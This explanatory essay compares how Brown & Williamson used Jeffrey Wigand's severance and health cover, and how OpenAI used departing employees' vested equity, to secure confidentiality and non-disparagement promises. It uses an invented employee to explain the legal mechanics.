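# Severance, health benefits and vested equity as leverage for silence, from tobacco to AI developers

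## What a departing employee is owed and what the employer can ask for

A separation agreement is a contract between an employer and a departing employee that sets the terms of the departure. Employers mostly use it to prevent lawsuits, but some have used it to keep former staff from talking. In 1993 the tobacco company Brown & Williamson fired its head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, and six months later sued him and stopped his severance pay and health cover. Wigand (2007) said in *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* that the company restored them only when he signed a much stricter secrecy agreement. In 2024 journalists published the exit papers that OpenAI (2024), the developer of ChatGPT, was giving its departing staff. They had 60 days to sign a release or lose equity they had already earned, and by signing they also promised not to disparage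 the company.

To judge either episode, one has to know what the company already owed and what it was asking for on top.

### Wages, severance and health insurance

Take an invented engineer, Dana, who resigns from a private software company in California after two and a half years.

A company owes a departing employee her final wages whether or not she signs anything, so they give it very little to bargain with. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Paydays, pay periods, and the final wages* sets out the state's rules. An employer must pay a dismissed worker immediately, including unused vacation, and must pay a worker who quits without notice within 72 hours of quitting. An employer that wilfully misses the deadline may owe a further day's pay for each day of delay, up to 30 days, so the penalty for paying a worker who earns $600 a day ten days late could reach $6,000. If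 the two sides disagree about the total, the employer must still pay the undisputed part "without requiring a release".

Severance is harder to classify. It is pay or benefits that an employer gives after the employment ends, often called salary continuation when the money comes in instalments. Federal wage law does not require it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Severance Pay* describes it as a matter of agreement between employer and employee, so whether Dana already has a right to it depends on when they agreed. Senior executives commonly negotiate severance when they take the job, according to *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, a guide from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. Those executives can insist on what the company has already promised. Other employees typically get the offer only as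 they leave, in a document that also asks them to give up legal claims, and their only choice is to accept or decline it.

The Texas Workforce Commission makes the same distinction. According to its *Severance Pay*, the agency enforces severance that an employer promised in writing, but not a parting payment the employer never committed to. The document's example is an offer letter promising three months' pay in thirds, at 30, 60 and 90 days after the last day of work. On day 31, that employee has received one third and has a good claim to the rest, but the employer still holds it. Wigand was in much the same position in September 1993. He had negotiated two years of salary and health cover, most of which he had yet to receive.

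A federal law known as COBRA lets most Americans who get health insurance through an employer stay on the employer's plan for up to 18 months after losing the job. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *FAQs on COBRA Continuation Health Coverage for Workers*, the former employee usually pays the whole premium, including the share that the employer used to contribute, plus two per cent, unless the employer chooses to help. If Dana's plan costs $1,500 a month and she had been paying $300 of it, staying on would cost her $1,530.

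The law lets her buy that cover but doesn't require the company to pay for it. Some employers include payment in a severance package; under OpenAI's exit letter, the cost fell to the employee. An employer that has agreed to pay the premium can also stop paying, and a former employee who cannot find the money within the 30-day grace period may lose the cover.

### Equity, and why it is hard to spend

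For someone like Dana, the larger sum is probably equity, a stake in the ownership or profits of the company. Equity often makes up most of what technology workers earn. Business Insider notes that they accept lower starting salaries in the hope of a large gain years later.

Vesting is how an employee earns equity by staying at the company. If a company grants Dana 4,000 units when she joins, and a quarter of them vest at the end of each year, she has earned 1,000 units after one year and 2,000 after two. If she leaves halfway through the third year, she still has 2,000, because the next quarter has not yet vested. (Under a monthly schedule, she would have 2,500.) At $100 a unit, her 2,000 vested units are worth $200,000.

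The other 2,000 units are unvested. The company meant them as pay for work she will now not do, and they normally lapse when she leaves, so letting her keep any of them would be a new benefit. She has already earned the vested units by working. When OpenAI's exit terms became public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, stated the ordinary understanding: "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop."

A company can, however, add a condition to the grant that an employee must meet after leaving to keep even vested units. The general term for losing them this way is forfeiture, while a clawback usually means the company takes back something it has already handed over. OpenAI's papers provided for both. An employee who did not sign the release within 60 days would lose the vested units, and one who signed and then broke some of its promises faced a claim to recover them. Warren and Trahan (2024),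 two members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that staff who criticised the company would lose everything that had vested. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted a message in which OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled any vested units and never would.

Even when nobody threatens to cancel them, units are hard to turn into cash. A former employee of a listed company can sell shares on the stock exchange. Dana cannot, because her company is private, and her contract probably bars her from selling to an outsider without permission. OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, which are claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. Those profits were a distant prospect. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding contract of a company through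 which staff held equity, opens with a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and is under no obligation to do so. In practice, a holder who wants cash waits for a tender offer, an organised sale at which holders of a private company's equity can sell some of it to the company or an investor.

The company controls most of what happens at that sale. Its board must authorise each offer and check whether other investors first have to waive a right to buy the shares themselves, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' guide, *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*. If the shares carry transfer restrictions, the company has to lift them for the sale, according to Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm. Federal rules usually require an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, though since April 2026 some cash offers by the company itself need last only ten, and once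 an offer closes, holders have to wait for the next one.

The company also chooses who may sell and how much. For current employees, a limit of 20% of vested shares is common, according to *Tender Offers*, a guide by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer. If Dana's company applied the same limit to people who had left, she could sell $40,000 of her $200,000 in units at one offer and would have to wait to sell the remaining 1,600 units.

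A company can keep a former employee from turning her equity into cash without cancelling any of it, by excluding her from a sale or giving her lower priority. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's earlier tender offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who had joined competitors, until the company told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees could participate equally. A former employee with equity in a private company may depend on its goodwill for years after leaving, whereas wages give the employer no such leverage once they are paid.

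### What the employer may ask for

Employers ask for four main promises, often in a single document, and OpenAI's release contained all of them.

A general release is a promise to give up legal claims against the other party. Companies want one because a dismissed employee may sue, and a release makes the cost of the departure predictable. The EEOC gives the example of a car-plant worker who accepted $100,000 in severance, signed a release and then sued over harassment by colleagues. The court enforced the release. She had given up her right to sue, but a release alone would not have stopped her from describing the harassment to a newspaper.

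The remaining promises are about speech. In a confidentiality agreement, the employee promises not to disclose specified information, whether favorable or damaging to the company. The definition of that information can extend well beyond trade secrets. OpenAI's definition covered computer programs and data, and also "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". Its staff had already signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined, and the exit papers left it in force.

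A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. OpenAI's version covered disparaging or derogatory statements made to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Defamation law already gives a company a remedy against damaging falsehoods, so the clause mostly adds control over true statements and opinions.

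Suppose Dana has made all these promises and tells an audience, "I read about the product recall in the newspaper like everyone else, and I think the management behaved disgracefully." She has probably broken the non-disparagement clause. She has not broken the confidentiality agreement, because she disclosed no confidential information, or the release, because she is not suing anyone. Suppose instead she says that the version due next spring is the best thing the company has ever built. If the company has not announced that version, she has broken the confidentiality agreement but not the non-disparagement clause.

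The fourth promise is to keep the agreement itself secret. If Dana turns down an interview by saying, "I can't comment, I signed something when I left," she has criticised nobody and revealed no product plans, but she may still have breached the agreement by hinting at what is in it. OpenAI's release bound the employee to keep its terms secret "now and forever", with exceptions for a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If one of them passed the terms on, the employee was liable. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who broke the story for Vox, as writing that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. This secrecy also affects outsiders, who cannot tell whether former staff are silent because they have no criticism or because they agreed not to voice it.

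All four promises have legal limits. An employee who has signed a release can still file a discrimination charge with the EEOC, for instance.

### New money and money already owed

A promise is usually a binding contract only if each side gives something in exchange for the other's promise, which lawyers call consideration. For releases, the EEOC defines consideration as something of value "to which a person is not already entitled", and adds that an employer cannot buy a release with a pension benefit or vacation pay that the employee has already earned. Its sample letter offers severance in addition to unused vacation pay. The only benefit OpenAI's release named for signing was that the employee would keep their vested units.

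Dana has $200,000 of vested equity. Suppose her company wants her to sign a non-disparagement clause. It could offer her $30,000 to sign, in which case she leaves with $230,000 in cash and units if she accepts and still has her $200,000 if she refuses. Or it could tell her that she keeps the units only if she signs, in which case she leaves with $200,000 if she signs and nothing if she refuses.

The clause can be worded identically in both versions. In the first, the company offers Dana $30,000, and she will refuse if she values being free to speak more than that. In the second, the company spends nothing, and refusing makes sense only if she values that freedom at more than $200,000. Someone who would never have agreed to stay silent for $30,000 may well do so to keep $200,000, particularly if that is most of her savings.

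With a clawback, the same difference persists after the employee accepts the money. Say Dana takes the $30,000 and criticises the company three years later. If the company can recover only the $30,000, she ends up roughly where she would have been if she had refused it. If it can also take her vested units, she is far worse off than if it had never made the offer, and that risk may deter her from speaking to reporters for years.

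The distinction is clear in Dana's case because the example stipulates what Dana is owed, but real companies dispute what they owe. Brown & Williamson stopped Wigand's payments while accusing him of breaking his contract by telling a colleague his salary. A company that thinks the other side has broken a contract may also think it can stop paying. OpenAI's staff had signed grant agreements that already made vested units conditional on a release, so the company could argue that the units had never been free of that condition. But its exit letter described what those agreements required as a "release of claims", and an employee reading that phrase on joining would have had no obvious reason to expect a ban on criticism.

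## Severance and health cover: Brown & Williamson and Jeffrey Wigand

Brown & Williamson hired Jeffrey Wigand at the end of 1988 to run its research and development. The company, based in Louisville, Kentucky, was the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States and belonged to the British group BAT Industries. Wigand had a doctorate in biochemistry and had spent most of his career at health-care companies. He said he took the job because he thought he could make a less harmful cigarette, but it also paid very well. *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), the 60 Minutes report on CBS that made him famous, put his salary and perks at more than $300,000 a year. *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, Brenner's 1996 profile for Vanity Fair, reports that he had a staff of 243 and a budget of more than $30 million.

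Wigand says the job soured within a year. Scientists from BAT's companies met in Vancouver to discuss safer cigarettes, and he says a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells, then cut the minutes from about 15 pages to three. Wells denied altering them. In 1992 Wigand read a report linking coumarin, a flavouring in one of the company's pipe tobaccos, to tumours in rats and mice. He wanted the coumarin removed at once, and says Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, refused because removing it would hurt sales. Lawyers for Sandefur and the company called Wigand's accounts of their conversations false. Whoever was right, a former research chief who made these claims in public could do the company a lot of damage in smokers' lawsuits.

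Years later, Brown & Williamson's lawyers asked Wigand, who was under oath, why he hadn't left the company. "Primarily the health care benefits for my daughter," he answered, according to the West Virginia Record's *'Insider' Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness*. The article is otherwise hostile to Wigand and dwells on the money that anti-tobacco lawyers gave his foundation, so its author had no obvious reason to offer him a sympathetic excuse. If he was telling the truth, fear of losing the insurance kept him in the job, and fairly quiet, before anyone threatened to take it away.

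### The dismissal and the package

Sandefur became chief executive in January 1993, and the company fired Wigand on 24 March. Wigand says it blamed his communication skills and performance. In its later explanation, the company described him as "less than truthful" and abusive to co-workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*.

Brown & Williamson's personnel files on Wigand were mixed. The full 60 Minutes transcript, which a senator placed in the Congressional Record (1996), describes good appraisals for his first three years and poor ones in the fourth. After his dismissal, the personnel director wrote a letter praising his technical knowledge. Gordon Smith, a lawyer speaking for the company, replied that Wigand's attorney had negotiated the letter and that the company would make no other statement about him.

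The package gave Wigand severance pay and health cover for his family until March 1995. Two years of severance would have come to about $600,000 if it matched his old salary and perks, though it may well have left out the perks.

It is less clear when Wigand became entitled to all this. 60 Minutes reported that his contract already provided for it. Frontline's *anatomy of a decision*, a chronology from the PBS documentary series, says he signed a confidentiality agreement in March 1993 to receive it. Wigand said in Focus 580's *The Tobacco Industry and the Safety of Tobacco Use*, a radio interview from about 2000, that he settled the terms only in June, without a lawyer. These accounts can all be true if the contract promised a package in principle and the two sides worked out the details that spring. In that case, months before it sued him, the company was already asking for secrecy in return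 for something it had promised.

Wigand at first expected to find another senior post, and he nearly got one through a headhunter in Chicago. He also reportedly complained about his severance to a friend still at Brown & Williamson, whom Frontline describes as another company executive, and the friend repeated the remarks to Wigand's old boss. Wigand has described his offence sometimes as discussing the package and sometimes as disclosing his salary. He did not tell the friend anything about cigarettes in any of these versions.

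### The suit and the second agreement

In September 1993 Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for breach of contract. The accounts disagree about what then happened to his pay and insurance.

60 Minutes reported that the company "cut off his severance and those vital health benefits". Wigand told the same story on the radio, in his 2007 testimony to Congress, and at 72 in the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand goes on the record about ‘The Insider’*. But Brenner writes that, according to the suit, his medical benefits "would be taken from him", which sounds like a demand the company had not yet carried out. Frontline published both versions. Its short biography, *Jeffrey Wigand*, says the company "wanted to take away" the medical benefits, while its chronology says the company suspended both the insurance and the severance in September and reinstated them in November.

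In one version, the family spent between one and three months without his pay, either uninsured or buying their own cover. In the other, they spent those months afraid that this would happen.

The company probably did stop paying. Wigand has said so consistently for about two decades, and Frontline's word "reinstated" makes little sense otherwise. Both versions could be true, because a company can ask a court to release it from a contract and stop paying while it waits. Still, much of the evidence comes from Wigand and his wife, Lucretia. In the Congressional Record transcript, Smith answers several accusations on the company's behalf, but the programme quotes nothing from him about the benefits. Brenner and Frontline paraphrase the company's complaint instead of quoting it.

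All the accounts agree that the dispute ended with Wigand signing a new confidentiality agreement, stricter than the first and binding for life, and keeping his benefits. Frontline dates the agreement to November 1993. One passage in Brenner's profile seems to place the negotiations in October 1994, but that date can't be right if, as she also writes, the threat of a lawsuit was already keeping him quiet that April.

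Wigand said on Focus 580 that the new agreement barred him from talking about tobacco without first speaking to the company and having a lawyer present. Brenner describes it as so strict that Wigand could breach it by discussing anything about the company.

The company had complained only that Wigand talked about his own pay, yet it dropped the complaint in return for control over what he said about its business. Frontline suggests a possible reason. By November, Brown & Williamson knew that the Justice Department had called Wigand to testify about a rival, Philip Morris, and its work on a "fire-safe" cigarette, one less likely to set furniture alight. That would explain why the company was so concerned about what he might say, but it doesn't prove that it sued because of the testimony.

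Wigand was already looking for someone to talk to. On 24 September 1993, the same month as the suit, he spoke by phone with Andrew McGuire, a burn-prevention campaigner he had watched at public meetings on fire-safe cigarettes. He asked McGuire to introduce him to members of Congress who could force him to testify. A witness compelled to testify is safer than one who volunteers, so the request suggests he was already worried about his secrecy obligations.

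Wigand told the Baltimore Post-Examiner that he "got nothing" for signing, except that the company temporarily took the "800-pound gorilla" off him. This slightly overstates it, because signing also ended a lawsuit he might have lost, and if he had broken the first agreement, the company could argue that it no longer owed him the money. But he already had the pay and insurance before September. Brown & Williamson was offering to return what he had already been promised, like Dana's employer in the version where she must sign to keep her units. Whether a court would have enforced the new agreement is a separate question.

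*The Insider*, the 1999 film about the case, dramatizes these events with a scene in which Sandefur summons Wigand to the office and threatens his severance and medical benefits unless he signs. Wigand said no such meeting took place.

### Why the insurance was so hard to give up

Wigand could live on much less money, and later did as a schoolteacher earning $30,000 a year, but his health insurance was harder to replace.

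The elder of Wigand's two young daughters with Lucretia had spina bifida, a condition in which the spine does not form properly before birth. According to Brenner, several doctors missed it before Wigand found a specialist who diagnosed it, and the girl then needed spinal surgery. By the time Brown & Williamson dismissed him, she needed expensive care every day.

In 1993 an American family with a sick child had few good options if it lost an employer's health plan. COBRA would normally have given the Wigands the right to stay on the plan for 18 months, but they would have had to pay the premiums just as the severance stopped. If the 18 months were counted from the dismissal, the right would have run out around September 1994, half a year before the package was due to end.

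After that they would have needed a new insurer. At that time, a new employer's plan could refuse to pay for a condition that someone already had, often for a year and occasionally for good. In most states, insurers that sold policies directly to families could turn down a sick child altogether. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 limited exclusions in employers' plans to 12 months in most cases and made the plans give credit for earlier cover. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 abolished nearly all such exclusions, first for children and from 2014 for adults.

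Suppose Wigand had found another research job in October 1993, and his daughter's care cost $2,000 a month (an invented figure). If the new plan excluded her condition for a year, he would have had to pay $24,000 himself, on top of premiums for insurance that didn't cover the family's main medical expense. He could not know in advance how a future employer's plan would treat her. Keeping the family on its plan probably cost Brown & Williamson very little for a company of its size, so it could threaten him with a loss far greater than what it would save by ending their coverage.

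The threat also strained the marriage. Brenner writes that Lucretia feared losing the medical package. She told 60 Minutes, "We almost lost our family as a unit," and said the couple had gone to counselling. Wigand said he signed because he could not let his family come to harm.

### While the payments lasted

When Wigand signed in November 1993, the package had about 16 months left to run. Because the company was paying him in instalments, it could stop again, as it apparently had in September. If it had paid him a lump sum, it would have had to sue to get any of the money back.

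Early in 1994 Lowell Bergman, a producer at 60 Minutes, was trying to understand a box of internal Philip Morris papers that someone had left on his porch. McGuire had given him Wigand's name. Wigand at first refused to see him, then met him at a Louisville hotel and agreed to interpret the papers for about $1,000 a day. According to the Baltimore Post-Examiner interview, Wigand's contract with CBS ruled out any questions about Brown & Williamson. The programme, broadcast in March 1994, reported that Philip Morris had shelved a fire-safe cigarette. Wigand was therefore willing to help expose a tobacco company, but not Brown & Williamson, which was paying for his daughter's care. If the second agreement covered tobacco in general, as he later described it, even this work may have broken it.

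On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified before Congress, and Sandefur said he believed nicotine was not addictive. Wigand watched at home on television. By his account, people inside Brown & Williamson routinely described their business as delivering nicotine. He was furious but said nothing in public. Brenner explains that he could not criticise Sandefur publicly "or his child might lose her medical insurance".

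Calling Sandefur a liar would not in itself have broken a confidentiality agreement. But Wigand's opinion mattered because of what he had seen inside the company, and explaining how he knew would have meant disclosing what he had seen.

The agreement may also have influenced what he said under oath. In April, apparently of the same year, a Justice Department lawyer came to Louisville to question him about fire-safe cigarettes. Wigand says he was worried about the agreement and followed the advice of Brown & Williamson's legal department to stick to the company line. He testified that a safe cigarette was impossible and that, as far as he knew, the company had never committed fraud. His opponents later used that testimony against him. There is only his word for this explanation, and a witness who changes his story has an obvious reason to blame outside pressure. If he was telling the truth,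 the agreement helped the company get favourable sworn evidence as well as his silence.

In private Wigand was much more forthcoming. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency then considering whether to regulate cigarettes, asked him to advise its experts and promised to protect his identity. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* says that he met secretly with the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, and explained how the industry altered nicotine chemically to strengthen its effect. Brenner adds that he may also have helped the agency get round a standard industry tactic, in which companies often answered a demand for documents by sending tons of them and leaving investigators to find the important ones. The FDA was able to ask Brown & Williamson for specific papers. Frontline says that by the end of that summer he had helped the agency obtain thousands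 of pages. The *Biography* on Wigand's own website says that Kessler has acknowledged this help as central to the agency's investigation.

60 Minutes reported that Wigand notified Brown & Williamson before he talked to investigators from Congress and the FDA, which is hard to reconcile with the secret meetings. He may have told the company about Congress but not the FDA. In the Baltimore Post-Examiner interview, he says he told its legal office only that Congress had contacted him, and that he honoured the agreement until he received death threats. Anonymous callers had threatened his daughters twice in April 1994. He told 60 Minutes that he did not know where the calls came from.

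Brown & Williamson's control over Wigand's severance and health cover did not stop him from giving the information to officials who could keep his name secret, but smokers did not hear it from him.

Wigand held out longer with Bergman. He kept saying that he could not talk about Brown & Williamson until his severance package was complete, in March 1995. He did not mention the second confidentiality agreement, which Bergman learned about only later. That agreement was for life, so it bound him as much in April 1995 as in February. The only change due in March was that the company would have no payments left to stop. This suggests that the pay and the insurance were holding him back more than the agreement was.

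However, other things were changing around the same time. In January 1995 Wigand started teaching at a Louisville high school, a job that normally comes with health insurance. In June he reviewed a set of journal articles based on leaked Brown & Williamson papers and saw research that he says the company had kept from him when he ran its laboratory. He has said those papers convinced him to go on the record.

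Wigand still did not speak as soon as the payments ended. The company could no longer cut off his benefits, but it could take him to court. When Bergman took the couple to dinner in March, Lucretia asked what they would do if the company sued, and Wigand worried about losing the house. In June his lawyer began negotiating with CBS over who would pay the legal costs if someone sued for libel. Wigand went on debating whether to speak all summer.

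Brown & Williamson may have brought all this on itself. Wigand told Brenner that he "probably would have gone away" and found a new job if the company had "just left me alone." But when the Focus 580 presenter asked him a few years later whether he would have come forward if the company had left him alone, he answered "Probably so," and credited his conscience. Both answers are guesses, and by 2000 he was a public figure with a reason to prefer the second.

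Wigand's September 1993 call to McGuire, who passed his name to Bergman, could help decide between them. The company sued Wigand the same month, and the accounts do not say whether the call or the suit came first. If he called because the company had just sued him, the suit led fairly directly to 60 Minutes. If he had arranged the call before he learned of the suit, he was already on his way to becoming a whistleblower.

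Mike Wallace of 60 Minutes interviewed Wigand in August 1995, on the 3rd according to Frontline and on the 5th by Wigand's recollection. Bergman gave Wigand a handwritten note promising that CBS would not broadcast the interview without his permission.

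## Vested equity: OpenAI's exit agreements

Under OpenAI's equity contracts, a departing employee's vested units lapsed after 60 days unless the employee signed a release, so anyone who ignored the paperwork stood to lose them without OpenAI having to do anything. Brown & Williamson, by contrast, had to sue Jeffrey Wigand, and apparently stop paying him, before it could use his severance package against him.

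The condition became public in May 2024, just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Nobody who had left the company would explain what was going on there. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) attributed this silence to a lifelong promise former staff had made not to criticise OpenAI. Anyone who refused to make the promise, or later broke it, could lose vested equity that Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Five days later, she published some of the documents in a second report.

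### What staff agreed to when they joined

Employees who received units signed a grant agreement. The units were also subject to the company agreement of Aestas, the holding company for staff equity. The version Piper published dates from 10 April 2023, and the important clause is on page 51, among provisions about vesting and capital accounts.

Under that clause, a departing holder had 60 days to deliver "a general release of claims" against the company and the other holders. If the holder missed the deadline, the company would cancel the units retroactively from the day of departure, and the holder would have to return any payouts received on them since then.

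Even an employee who read this carefully would have had little reason to expect a ban on criticism. OpenAI described the release as covering matters "up to and including" the departure, whereas a promise not to disparage the company covers later conduct. The clause also limited what the company could demand. For example, the release could not take away a holder's rights over anything that happened after they left, which would have made it look even more like a settlement of past disputes.

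The one warning was the requirement that the release be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". A suspicious lawyer might have asked to see the form before letting a client join, but few recruits are likely to have gone that far. Piper wrote on X that nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought. The wording also made it risky for a departing employee to submit their own plain release of claims instead, because OpenAI could reject it.

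Former employees who had signed the release could not warn new employees about it, because they had also promised to keep it secret. New employees could therefore accept equity without knowing what earlier employees had agreed to in order to keep theirs.

### What they read when they left

OpenAI's exit letter mostly covers routine matters such as final pay, expense claims, the return of laptops and the end of health cover. One paragraph states that the employee must sign "a release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep any vested units, and that OpenAI will provide the agreement "if applicable". An employee could not have learned about the ban on criticism from the letter alone.

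Another paragraph declares the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company. The withdrawal started the 60-day period and reduced the former employee to what the company agreement calls an assignee, who receives payouts but cannot vote or inspect the company's books.

The release is a separate document, titled "General Release", with 25 numbered paragraphs. The first paragraph lists the vested units as what the employee gets for signing. The promise not to disparage OpenAI is in the fourteenth paragraph, after a promise not to interfere with the company's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors. The non-disparagement promise has no end date, which is why Piper described it as lasting for the rest of a person's life.

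Several less conspicuous paragraphs would have made the promise harder to escape. By signing, employees declared that they were acting voluntarily and without duress, and that they had not relied on any statement by OpenAI's representatives outside the document. If a manager had assured a departing employee that the company would never use the agreement against them, the employee would have signed a statement denying that this assurance influenced their decision.

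Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco, though either side could ask a court for an injunction. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could claim damages and its legal costs as well as the units. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post about the exit agreements, calls this liability unbounded and potentially ruinous. The release sets no limit on damages, but OpenAI would normally have to prove how much the criticism had cost it.

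The release also made exceptions that left former staff free to give information to government agencies, exercise certain rights under labour law and talk about sexual harassment. But these exceptions would have been little help to an employee who wanted to tell a journalist they were worried that OpenAI was being careless with a dangerous technology.

### Other powers over the units

Signing the release did not make the units safe, because the company agreement gave OpenAI other ways to reach them.

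One was cancellation. OpenAI could remove a holder if it decided in good faith that keeping them would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company", and it then had "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce their units to zero. Piper summarised this as a power to cancel the vested equity of anyone the company dismissed. The text is somewhat narrower, since OpenAI first needed one of several listed grounds, and it isn't clear that the power covered someone who had simply resigned. Still, the good-faith requirement might not have protected a prominent critic, because the company could sincerely believe that the critic was bad for its interests.

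OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time, whether or not they wanted to sell, at what the agreement calls fair market value. The former employee would then have missed any later growth. If OpenAI had forced someone to sell 2,000 units at $100 each and the price later tripled, they would have received $200,000 for units that were later worth $600,000.

The third power was control over tender offers. The holding company's manager, an OpenAI company with Altman as chief executive, set the date and price of each sale and decided how many units people could sell and who could take part. Holders needed the company's consent to transfer their units any other way. OpenAI could therefore have kept a critic from selling for twenty years while truthfully saying that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

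Holders can worry about their units even without a threat. In July 2026, more than two years after OpenAI withdrew the exit terms, a former researcher told Fortune (2026) about the stress of having vested OpenAI equity still locked up. "It's this huge proportion of my net worth," he said. He suspected most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on it, presumably because they were busy working.

### Seven days to sign

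The equity papers gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven days of OpenAI sending it. Someone who left on 1 June would have had until 31 July to protect their units. If OpenAI sent the release on 3 June, however, it would have lapsed on 10 June, and the employee would have had to ask for another copy.

In her second report, Piper described two cases in which the papers expired after seven days, although OpenAI's company agreement allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to review them, and an OpenAI representative replied by email that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks. The company answered that failing to sign "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone and that it was "just doing things by the book".

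Piper asked four specialists in employment and labour law about the terms and the company's conduct. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". A week is very little time to find a lawyer and have them read a release, a grant agreement and a company agreement of more than 50 pages. The lawyer would have needed to read all three to give good advice about what the client could lose.

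A third former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. In the later papers it sent him, OpenAI no longer warned that he might lose his units, but wrote that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Barring him from these sales may have been easier to defend than cancelling his units, because the company agreement plainly let the manager choose who could sell. The practical difference for the employee was small, at least until OpenAI paid out profits or listed its shares.

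When Piper asked whether OpenAI used this tactic, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. The spokesperson didn't say what would happen to someone who refused to sign. The reply could also be true even if former employees got a smaller allocation or a lower priority, as they reportedly did in some earlier sales.

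Most of the former staff gave in, according to Piper. Many of them probably had no plans to criticise OpenAI, so promising not to would have seemed a small concession when they signed, while refusing might have cost them more than they had ever earned in salary.

### Daniel Kokotajlo leaves without signing

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team and resigned in April 2024. According to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

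Kokotajlo did not sign the release. Another forum user asked how much he had given up by refusing, and wondered about raising money to replace some of it. He answered that the equity was difficult to value but "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He gave no dollar figure, and added that his family was doing fine and that people shouldn't worry about them.

Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI later. He wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, that he was a little scared of media attention, and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Without a specific scandal to reveal, he had nothing definite to weigh against the money.

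He pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. He could say that OpenAI's leaders were behaving recklessly, but he could not publish their research plans to prove it. However, he had never promised to hide the terms of the release, and he seems to have been the first former employee to say openly that he had turned it down.

He was probably not the first to refuse to sign. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had never taken away vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents".

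Kokotajlo wrote about the equity as something he had already given up, but under the company agreement he may still have had it. If his employment ended in the month he resigned, his 60 days would have run out no earlier than 31 May. By 22 May OpenAI was telling Vox that it would not cancel anyone's vested units. Kokotajlo made his decision believing he would lose his units, but the publicity came before the deadline, so nobody found out what OpenAI would have done without it.

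### What the executives knew

On 18 May, Altman responded to Piper's first report by writing on X that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, accepted responsibility for it and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave staff more detail in a message leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He said it was his fault that it had lasted so long.

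The 2019 date is plausible because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no equity to give its staff until that year, when it set up a profit-making arm. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the lifelong promises not to criticise the company to at least 2017. If both dates are right, OpenAI was asking departing employees for the promise before it had any equity to use as leverage.

That sequence allows a fairly innocent explanation. When the new equity papers required a release, someone may have reused the company's existing exit agreement, including its non-disparagement clause. The 2024 release looks like an adapted template. Two of its paragraphs are blank, and it mentions a non-competition obligation that it doesn't contain. It also refers to "founders" and "portfolio companies", terms more typical of an investment firm's paperwork, though OpenAI did have a fund that invested in start-ups.

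But an old form does not explain the whole arrangement. Somebody at OpenAI, or a lawyer working for it, wrote the first paragraph of the release, which makes the vested units the employee's only reward for signing. The staff who warned departing employees about their equity also understood that it was tied to signing, as did whoever thought of using tender offers as leverage when one employee held out. The threat was therefore deliberate at some level of the company, though how high is disputed.

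Kwon has the most to explain because his name is on the exit letter as general counsel, alongside that of Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel. The letter is short and includes a one-sentence warning that an employee must sign a release to keep their units. Kwon may have let the personnel department put his signature on a standard form without reading each copy. Even so, a general counsel would normally be expected to know what the company's standard release contained and what the company gave in exchange for it.

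The timing is also awkward for Kwon. One set of exit papers that Piper published is dated 29 April 2024. If Kwon's team noticed the provision about a month before his message, OpenAI was probably still sending out the old terms after that. The team may have been slowly rewriting the documents, but OpenAI could have stopped threatening people in the meantime.

Piper also reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. His name is printed in the company's signature block. The release contained the non-disparagement clause, so he has the most direct link to that clause of the executives involved.

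Altman signed the company agreement of April 2023 three times, once for the manager of the holding company and twice on behalf of its members, for whom the manager held a power of attorney. He therefore approved the 60-day condition and the control over tender offers for both sides of the contract, 13 months before he wrote that he hadn't known.

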